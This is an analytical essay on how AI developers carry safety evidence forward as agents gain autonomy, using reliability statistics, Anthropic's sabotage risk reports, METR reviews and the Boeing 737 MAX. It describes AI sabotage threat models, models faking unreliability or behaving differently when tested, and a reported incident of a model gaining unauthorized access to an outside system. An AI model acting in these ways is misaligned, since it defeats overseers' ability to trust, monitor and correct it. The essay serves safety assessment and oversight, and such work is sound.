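The rule of three doesn't help a developer much in predicting whether the next stretch of work will go well. If the failure rate were 3/*n*, the chance of another *n* clean tasks would be only 5%. Most developers have better grounds for confidence than that, because they checked the system before using it.

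Bayesian inference combines such prior confidence with the record. It normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial claim that the developer can defend, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It then fills in the remaining probabilities in the way that gives the least favorable answer.

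Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, need just one number, θ, the prior probability that the system has no fault capable of causing the failure in question. They prove that in the worst case, a faulty system has a single failure rate *p*. After *n* clean tasks, the chance of *m* more is then

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

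with *p* set to whatever value makes the result lowest. The bottom line is the chance of the record so far, and the top line is the chance of that record plus *m* further clean tasks.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents have no relevant fault, so θ is 90%. Each of the other 100 has a fault that causes a failure about once in 14,000 tasks. After 10,000 tasks, all 900 fault-free agents and about 49 of the faulty ones have clean records. About 25 of those 49 fail over the next 10,000 tasks, so 924 of the 949 agents, or 97.4%, still have clean records.

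The worst case in this example is a fault that causes one failure in 14,000 tasks. A fault that caused a failure every 100 tasks would almost certainly have done so already, and one that caused a failure every ten million would probably not cause one in the next 10,000 tasks either. The table gives the worst-case chance that the next step is free of failures, for different values of θ and different step sizes.

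| Prior confidence (θ) | Step a tenth as long as the record | Step as long as the record | Step ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

For a step ten times as long as the record of safe operation, nearly all the confidence comes from θ, the developer's confidence before the agent did anything. If θ is 90%, the record adds less than three percentage points.

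A prior that looks pessimistic can give a dangerously optimistic result. Suppose a developer assumes that a faulty agent is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 100%. This implies that most faults would show up almost at once. Under this assumption, with θ at 90%, 100 clean tasks would give 99.9% confidence in the next 100, whereas the worst-case figure is 97.4%.

The argument no longer holds after a single failure, because a system that has failed has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers would normally take a failed system out of service until they had fixed the fault or shown that it was tolerable, and a fixed system needs a new prior.

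### Growing in small steps

Bishop and colleagues use the formula to plan how quickly a fleet of driverless cars can grow. In a process they call bootstrapping, a little safe operation justifies somewhat more, and if that also goes well, it justifies more still. The developer chooses a target, such as a 95% chance of no mishap, and calculates how much longer the fleet can operate while meeting it. This is called the confidence horizon. With θ at 92%, the horizon is five times as long as the record. At 82% it is the same length as the record, and at 50% it is a fifth as long.

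The horizon is an amount of work, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, a horizon of five times the record lasts only about a year and a half after a first year without failures. An AI company can expand its fleet much faster. If it has run an agent for a year and then starts 100 times as many copies overnight, the same horizon lasts 18 days.

A developer can be more confident about each step if the steps are small, but small steps don't remove a fault. A company that wants 10,000 more tasks from its agent can approve them all at once with 97.4% confidence that none will fail, or approve 1,000 with 99.6% confidence and then decide again. If the agent has a fault that causes a failure once in 14,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure in the 10,000 tasks is about 51% either way. If the company keeps extending the agent's work forever, the worst-case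 chance that it never fails falls back to the initial 90%.

The company gains the chance to stop after the first failure, and time to find the fault by other means. That is worth a lot only if the company can recover from the first failure.

Koopman (2022), in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, objects that bootstrapping from accident-free testing puts other road users at undue risk, even when it starts from the belief that the system is "probably perfect". Koopman suggests bootstrapping on the safety case instead. The objection is serious for the method of Bishop and colleagues, because the people exposed to the remaining 10% usually have no say in choosing θ. It also fits with a delta safety case, in which a clean record can support a claim but can't replace the argument for the next step.

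The choice of θ is especially hard to defend for AI. For conventional software, a developer might point to earlier products that proved sound, or to checks known to catch most faults. Even for such software, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, thought the theory needed testing by experiment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly assessments made before operation can go wrong.

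Nobody can credibly claim to be 90% sure that a large language model has no input that would lead it to do serious harm. The 2022 paper allows a weaker claim, that the failure rate is probably below some tiny figure, but this works only if the risk at that rate is negligible over the whole next step. The method suits simple safeguards better. A developer could reasonably be 90% sure that a short program that blocks refunds above $50 has no relevant fault, and then use its clean record to support extending its use.

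### What the record leaves out for an AI agent

The formulas assume that future tasks are like past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and Waymo's miles on city streets were weak evidence about freeways for the same reason. A new tool changes an agent's inputs, a wider permission changes what it can do, and a longer task adds hours that the record doesn't cover. Strictly, the formulas apply only to a larger amount of the same work, such as the same refunds for more customers, which isn't an increase in autonomy.

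The old record can still count if the developer shows that the change does not make the system less safe, which may be possible for a bug fix. Extra access usually adds ways to fail, so the developer has to make this argument separately for each kind of failure. If a refund agent starts to read a second courier's delivery records, its record of never exceeding the payment limit can still count, because separate software enforces the limit, but its record of correct decisions can't, because those decisions now depend on new information.

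AI test runs are often not independent. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks 100 times each and sees no failures. If the outcome depends entirely on the task, the developer has 100 trials, not 10,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. Usually the outcome depends only partly on the task, so the limit falls somewhere between the two. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers and found that one of OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for workplace agents, accounts for this dependence by grouping all the cases derived from the same source task and calculating its margins of error from the 76 groups.

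The tasks an agent completes in real work may not be independent tests of its safety. A thousand refund claims after one delayed shipment may be nearly identical. Copies of an agent share weights, so a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can also carry one mistake into many later tasks.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if failures go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, in how many patients and for how long. If a company notices only one in five of its agent's serious failures, the upper limit on the serious failure rate after 10,000 tasks with no recorded failures is 0.15%, five times the 0.03% given by the rule of three. Reducing human review lets more failures go unnoticed just as the company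 starts to rely on the record.

The old record may reflect the reviewers' work as well as the agent's. If 10,000 tasks caused no outage because reviewers rejected 20 dangerous changes, the agent's own record contains 20 failures, and the rule of three, which assumes no failures, doesn't apply. Even if the reviewers never had to reject anything, the agent might behave differently without them, much as a model might when it recognizes a test. More tasks under the same review can't rule that out. A company can get better evidence by letting the agent work without prior review on a system where mistakes are reversible, then checking a random sample of tasks, as long as the agent can't tell which ones will be checked.

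### Trial runs in which a person acts

Before granting a permission, a company can let the agent propose each action and have a person carry it out or refuse. These trials use real tasks, so there is much less doubt about whether they resemble the work. They show what the agent would try to do with the permission, and the company can count dangerous proposals without suffering their consequences.

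The number of past proposals needs to be large. After 3,000 proposals with no dangerous ones, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous proposals is 0.1%. At that rate, an agent taking 300 actions a day would do something dangerous about every three days.

Refused proposals are harder to interpret. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may not have been necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A company can similarly carry out a refused action on a copy of its system. It should also record the reason for each refusal, because a log that lumps clumsy proposals together with dangerous ones doesn't show how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that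 records this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Once a person changes an action, the rest of the task no longer shows what the agent would have done alone. If people intervene at one step in 50, only about 13% of 100-step tasks run without intervention. The trial therefore gives plenty of evidence about single actions and much less about long tasks. Routing actions through a person also slows the agent, so the trial can't show whether staff could stop it when it runs at full speed.

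People may approve proposals too readily after seeing hundreds of good ones. To check for this, the company can have someone handle a sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposals, then compare that person's decisions with what the agent proposed.

If the trial goes well, the company can let the agent act alone on a small number of tasks. After 10,000 clean proposals, the formula would support a step of 1,000 tasks with 99.6% confidence, if θ really is 90% and the person's presence made no difference. But for any failure that depends on the person being absent, *n* is still zero when the agent starts working alone.

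## How AI developers have carried safety claims from one model to the next

An agent's clean record supports claims about more work of the same kind by the same model. AI developers also make continuity arguments, inferring that a new model is probably safe because it was made in much the same way as earlier models that gave no sign of trouble. This inference is bolder than reusing evidence after a change of permissions, because the weights are new. It is tempting because a new model has hardly any record of its own at release.

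Anthropic has made this argument in a series of public reports since October 2025, and has changed how much it relies on the argument. The reports are mainly about sabotage, in which an AI model with access to an organization's systems tampers with those systems or the organization's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research.

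### A report designed for reuse

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, introduced the first of the series as practice for obligations the company might face later. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible, based on three claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
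- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare cases.

Anthropic used evidence from earlier models to support the first two claims about Opus 4. It considered whether Opus 4 might only be pretending to be unreliable. The model's mistakes fitted a trend of slow improvement across several models, all of them clearly limited. If Opus 4 was faking, models must have changed quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable, able to fake unreliability and inclined to do so. Anthropic thought this very unlikely.

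Anthropic wrote its report on Opus 4 so that it could also cover later models, and listed the conditions those models would have to meet. Because a new model would have no evidence from use after release, Anthropic left out most of that evidence for Opus 4. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The report's evidence ended on August 20, 2025, and by the time the report came out on October 28, Anthropic had already published system cards (the testing reports that accompany new models) for the two models the report didn't cover.

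Anthropic's safety claim for Opus 4 relied on four things: the limits on what the model could do, its lack of persistent dangerous goals, its similarity to models Anthropic knew better, and the monitoring and security measures around it. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any one of them could substantially raise the risk. Giving Opus 4 more autonomy would have weakened the monitoring and security measures without affecting its similarity to earlier models.

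### The argument, premise by premise

In February 2026, Anthropic published a second report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult judgments about whether each model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic could not reuse the claim about tens of minutes, because Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability. It argued instead that Opus 4.6 was limited in how much it could reason without showing it and in carrying out complex long-term plans. With the safeguards in place, these limits made ambitious sabotage very difficult. Continuity, which had been a supporting point in 2025, now came first:

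1. People had used earlier models, including Opus 4.5, so widely and for such important work that a model consistently pursuing dangerous goals would probably have given itself away.
2. Nobody had seen significant warning signs, although Anthropic and outside researchers had looked for them.
3. Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in its training, and Opus 4.5 was not dramatically less capable.
4. Opus 4.6 was therefore very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursued consistently.

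Anthropic said this argument could not show that all its future models would be safe. It also said the argument could fail in two ways even between similar models. Someone might tamper with the training data, so that the usual training process produced an unusual model. Or a model might be so careful to avoid being caught that it did nothing noticeable for months. Anthropic thought the second was very unlikely without less careful misbehavior appearing first.

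The first premise depends on how people used the earlier models. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that serious sabotage would be very unlikely if people were heavily involved in reviewing a weak model's work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight. As with a single agent's record, a clean history under heavy review is weak evidence of how a new model will behave with less review.

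The second premise, that there were no warning signs, depends on how well people looked for them. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to an outside system in January, before the February report came out. This serious incident went unnoticed in the company's records for about seven months, so "no warning signs" partly meant that nobody had found any yet. The incident doesn't show that the model had a hidden goal.

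The number of models a company has made also limits how confident it can be. The claim is about the kind of model that Anthropic's training process tends to produce, so each model counts as one trial, however many millions of conversations it has had. Suppose a company has made ten models and knows that none had dangerous goals. Even if the ten were independent, the company could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of models made this way have dangerous goals. To support a lower figure, it would need other reasons to trust its training.

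Anthropic gave two such reasons. The first was that its training didn't reward the pursuit of power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 score each training environment (a set of tasks with a way of grading them) from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to change the wider world. The scoring failed to run on a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18. The check is useful, but it used one Claude model to check the training of the next, and both models might miss the same problems.

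The second reason was that researchers who deliberately tried to train misaligned models had found it hard to give them consistent or subtle bad goals. Small changes to the normal training process weren't enough to produce such goals. These experiments mostly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, all weaker than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic based its case for Opus 4.6 on three claims: the model's continuity with earlier models, tests that had found no sign of dangerous goals, and the model being very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests. It considered none of these sufficient on its own. Anthropic again rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

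Anthropic then reused almost all of the case. The February edition of its company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) repeats the four claims about sabotage and the rating. It also includes separate alignment assessments of two variants, a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and a government version of Sonnet 4.5. Assessing these separately instead of relying on similarity was sensible, because making a model refuse less changes its behavior.

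### A better-behaved model with a higher risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was much more capable, including at working around restrictions, and Anthropic's staff used it more autonomously than any earlier model.

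These statements are compatible because Anthropic split the risk into two parts, the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a new model attempts harm half as often per task as the old one, but does four times as many tasks without supervision, and its attempts are twice as likely to succeed. The expected number of successful attempts is then four times as high. Better behavior can therefore justify only a limited increase in autonomy, and a developer who cites it should say how large an increase it justifies.

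Anthropic also gave the continuity argument less weight than before, because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It still thought the argument provided some evidence, because the two models were developed similarly enough in the ways that matter most for alignment. It redacted some of the accompanying text to protect intellectual property, so outsiders can't fully check how similar the training was.

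The first premise had also changed. In February, Anthropic argued that earlier models had been used so much that dangerous goals would probably have shown. In April, it said that those models could not reliably hide such goals across heavy use, which makes their clean record more convincing. But this premise gets harder to reuse as models improve. Once a model might be able to hide its goals, its clean record is weak evidence about its own goals and even weaker evidence about its successor's.

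The experiments in training misaligned models also became weaker evidence. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was much more capable than the models in one of those studies, which significantly limited its confidence in applying the findings.

Anthropic could no longer rule out any route to sabotage by limited access alone, because Mythos Preview had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about. The model still had no permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who can access what. Granting that permission would not have changed the argument carried over from earlier models, but Anthropic would have had to rewrite its argument about whether a sabotage attempt could succeed.

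### What dropped out along the way

Anthropic's successive ratings are not directly comparable because they covered slightly different routes to catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine specific routes in 2025 and eight in February, when it no longer had a separate section on leaks intended to damage the developer. In 2025 that was the route Anthropic had been least able to rule out, though it had also considered such leaks the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm.

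In April, Anthropic examined six routes, and no longer included sabotage inside other AI companies or sabotage of government decisions. It set aside routes that depended on outside use because only a few customers had access to Mythos Preview. That was reasonable as long as access stayed restricted. An engineer would record the restricted release as context in the safety case, so that a wider release would automatically put those two routes back on the list.

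Between February and April, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threat in one way and broadened it in another. The April definition excluded innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, which the February one had included, but it also covered actions that raised the risk of "significantly harmful" outcomes, not only catastrophic ones. Excluding innocent mistakes matters for autonomy in particular, since an agent that works for days without review can do a lot of damage by mistake. Another part of the safety case would have to cover those mistakes.

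While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks with a model of this capability, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. A safety case for a more capable model therefore needs to show that these processes have improved, and can't just reuse the conclusion that they were good enough.

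Reusing the text can also be risky. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic clarified that its staff had red-teamed one key component of a monitoring system rather than the full system. Anyone who had copied the original passage into the next model's safety case would have overstated the testing.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises a different problem. It praises Anthropic for discussing whether misalignment could spread across a model's deployment, and largely agrees with the analysis, but reports that none of Anthropic's later sections on overall risk refer to that discussion. In a GSN diagram, the discussion would have no arrow to the top goal, so a change that affected it would not prompt a recheck of the overall rating. The gap is important for agents with long tasks, because problems can develop during use, after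 the training that the continuity argument covers.

### Why one rating rose in August

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. The executive summary of the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026) first rated the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected on June 25 to "very low" to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the company raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

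So the rise came at least partly from new evidence rather than a new model. Anthropic still lacked some of that evidence in September, when it was only planning its alignment assessment of AISI's July incident. A safety case needs a way to reopen claims even when nobody has changed anything, but Anthropic reopened this one only when it prepared its next regular report.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for work such as writing software and generating training data. Anthropic considered it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

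Whether two models are similar enough for a continuity argument depends on how similarity is measured. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, which Mowshowitz calls a big jump. A high score raises a difficulty, because a company will want to leave a model unsupervised if it can do a researcher's work.

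By August, Anthropic had rebuilt the argument around eight claims. The third is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with earlier models (Claim 3.1) is one of four grounds for it, along with experience deliberately training misaligned models, the new models' specific training, and their alignment assessment.

Because the claim covers only "unknown" misalignment, the evidence from earlier models has less to support. Anthropic now makes a separate claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and another about severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. This division is an improvement because a developer whose models have broken into real systems can no longer say that there were no warning signs, but it can still argue that the break-ins were not signs of a hidden and consistent goal.

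Anthropic says that experience with earlier models makes this kind of misalignment "unlikely", that two of the other grounds make it only "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". The four can support that stronger conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose earlier models suggest a 10% chance that a new one is badly misaligned, and the alignment assessment would catch four in five such models. If the assessment finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if misaligned models could usually tell that they were being tested, and the assessment caught only one in five, the chance would still be about 8%. The 10% estimate might also be too low, because earlier models might have behaved well only when they noticed the tests.

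Anthropic says one limitation of its case is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If that happened, Claim 3.1 would fail without any sign of it in the earlier models.

| Report | Main models | Role of earlier models | Sabotage or misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | One of four supports | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Central to the first of four claims | Very low but not negligible |
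| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Some evidence, with less weight than before | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | One of four grounds for one of eight claims | Low |

None of these ratings comes with a number. In 2025, Anthropic said that it didn't understand the routes to harm well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. Without a number, a manager who wants to give an agent more autonomy can't calculate whether doing so would use up the remaining margin.

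### A stricter test, and other developers

The EU Code of Practice's shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models generally excludes a new model with higher benchmark scores than the earlier one. This is a stricter test of similarity than Anthropic used in February, when it required only that the earlier model not be dramatically less capable. A model as far ahead of its predecessor as Mythos Preview would probably not qualify for the Code's shortcut.

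A developer that passes the Code's test can skip some of the work, whereas Anthropic used continuity as one source of evidence in an assessment it was carrying out anyway. Anthropic's approach is safer because the developer still has its tests of the new model if the continuity argument turns out to be wrong.

Other companies' reports contain less of an argument. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has substantially more evidence relevant to loss of control, such as evidence about monitoring, than xAI's card for Grok 4.1. It rates Meta's report on its Muse Spark model higher because Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment of that risk. When a report only lists test results, the next author can see what the developer measured but not which conclusion each result supports, and so can't trace which conclusions a new tool would put in doubt.

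An assessment can also cover a company's activities at a given time instead of a particular model. In a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents that four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, used internally from February 16 to March 16. Assessing a fixed period suits incremental increases in autonomy better than reporting on each model, because the assessment can cover whatever permissions the agents had at the time, including new permissions for old models.

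### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR identified the extension of Anthropic's argument to future models as part of Anthropic's claim, alongside the rating for Opus 4 and 4.1. Identifying the extension separately is good practice because a reviewer who approves a conclusion about one model may otherwise seem to have approved applying it to later models.

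In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In one, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version dated February 11, METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. The other covers a revised version that Anthropic had sent on March 3. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the revised version, and promised another review if other changes affected its opinion.

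METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the company-wide February report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support this claim. It said that the survey's sample was too small and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

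METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because since the release of Opus 4.6 its own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question, and there had been no public reports of the model automating any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence.

A safety claim that is true but backed by inadequate evidence is risky to reuse, because having passed review makes it look like a sound baseline. The evidence that persuaded METR was specific to Opus 4.6, and some of it existed only because people had already been using the model for months. A developer who carried the claim over to a stronger model would have only the survey to support it. Reviewers can prevent this by stating which evidence persuaded them, as METR did here.

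Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response, so METR also published an updated review. METR still recommended reading the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it. Keeping both versions is useful because readers who see only a revised argument may not realize how weak the first one was.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument behind the new "low" rating. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that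 METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

A reviewer who sees only the report can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but not whether the developer left something out. This matters a great deal for a continuity argument, because its second premise is that nobody found any warning signs.

### What embedded assessors may publish

Anthropic has since given METR closer access. On October 15, it announced that it had begun letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company hardware and workspace, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

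Outsiders with this kind of access could check the premises themselves by searching the records for warning signs, comparing how two models were trained, and seeing which permissions agents have in practice. Even preparing material for outsiders can help. Anthropic found the January incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Assessors with more access also see more of what a company wants to keep secret. For METR's high-access November review of the automated-research section, Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

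In the accompanying document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used that right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The October review, for which METR had much less access, had no redactions.

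When the assessor learns more from evidence that readers cannot see, readers must take more of its conclusions on trust. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, which makes the reliance on trust harder to accept.

As a partial remedy, METR published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. A developer could publish a similar table for every claim it carries over from an earlier model, listing the supporting evidence, which model that evidence came from, and who outside the company has seen it. Later reviewers could then at least see which parts of the argument nobody had examined since the last model.

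## How small approved changes add up

When developers update a safety case, they usually compare the new version of the system with the previous one. Each comparison can be sound even if the accumulated changes have taken the system far from the version that assessors examined in full.

### How the risk grows

Suppose a company approves any change that adds at most *e* to an agent's yearly chance of causing serious harm, and compares each version only with its predecessor. After *n* changes, the chance could have risen by as much as *n* × *e*, even if every review was correct. If *e* is 0.1 percentage points, a company that grants one permission a week could add 5.2 points in a year. If the rule instead lets each change raise the risk by up to 5% of its current level, the increases compound, and after 52 weeks the risk could be nearly 13 times what it was.

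The effect of a small step is also hard to measure. If an agent fails 1% of its test tasks and a new permission raises that to 1.1%, the developer would need well over 100,000 tasks with each version to detect the difference reliably. A test of 1,000 tasks would usually miss it. After 20 steps that each add 0.1 percentage points, the failure rate is 3%, and a 1,000-task test would produce about 30 failures, compared with about 10 for the original version. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so comparing the latest version with the original can reveal an increase that was too small to detect at each step.

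The limit of *n* × *e* holds only if each reviewer counts all of a change's effects, including its effects in combination with earlier changes. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to read suppliers' emails from the first week, edit supplier records from the sixth, and pay invoices of up to $500 from the twelfth. Each new permission looks like a small step. But once the agent has all three, a fraudster can email it details of a "new" bank account, which the agent may record and then pay. A reviewer who examined only the payment permission could miss this, because the agent's access to email had not changed for months.

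### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) calls the MAX the 12th derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous generation's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

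MCAS gained power in stages. An earlier version on an Air Force tanker used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version used one sensor at a time and lacked the other two protections. Boeing first designed it to act only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the final report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

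The redesigned MCAS could also activate at the G-forces of ordinary level flight. Without the G-force condition, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor was enough to set it off, as happened in both crashes. On the Lion Air flight in 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

### Which assessments Boeing updated

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the findings of a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Together with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the House committee, the team established much of what Boeing did with its safety documents after the redesign:

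| Document or analysis | What happened |
|---|---|
| Design requirements | Boeing updated them with the new limit and the lower speeds |
| Hazard rating | Pilots rechecked it in a simulator, and it stayed the same |
| System safety assessment | Boeing did not update it, because it considered high speed the critical case |
| Analysis of combined failures | Boeing did not revise its treatment of sensor failures |
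| Certification plans | Boeing did not add the extension to low speeds |
| Pilots' manual | The FAA let Boeing remove references to MCAS |

Boeing rechecked the hazard in a simulator, but NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement and not the sensor failure that might cause it. A faulty sensor would also shake the captain's control column and make the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the accident flights therefore faced several problems at once, instead of the one clear problem the test pilots faced. Boeing had rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so its hazard assessment did not require a second sensor.

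That rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing assumed four seconds, based on FAA guidance that allows one second to recognize a failure and three to react. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported those times and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer.

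Raising the limit made this assumption much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached the old limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, before anyone expected the pilots to act. It needed about nine seconds to reach the new limit, so how far the stabilizer moved now depended on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing also assumed that the pilots would fully correct each movement, and concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one.

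Boeing had evidence against the four-second figure. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing cited this result in internal documents for years but never told the FAA, since no specific rule required it to. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it let an agent act ten times as fast but kept its old estimate of how quickly staff could intervene.

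### How reviewing only the differences contributed

The Changed Product Rule required Boeing to assess each change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so the review did not cover them. But the sensors' readings affected MCAS, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine "areas affecting a change".

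The same recommendation would improve how engineers trace changes through an AI safety case. They normally start from the changed part and follow its effects outward, but they should also work backward to the unchanged parts that supply its inputs. In the purchasing example, the email inbox is the sensor. Adding the payment permission doesn't change the inbox, but a message in it can now cause a payment.

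The gap was harder to spot because Boeing wrote many of its certification documents as revisions of documents for the older 737, which scattered the description of MCAS over several of them. Boeing employees also had a reason to play down the novelty of MCAS, since stressing it could bring "greater certification and training impact", according to the minutes of a 2013 meeting. They planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly discussed MCAS by name with the FAA and called it new. It also said that it had disclosed the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests.

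Both accounts can be true, because the FAA could have known that MCAS existed without understanding what the redesigned version could do. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, an FAA official who didn't know about the change agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. By November 2016, the FAA had also delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing.

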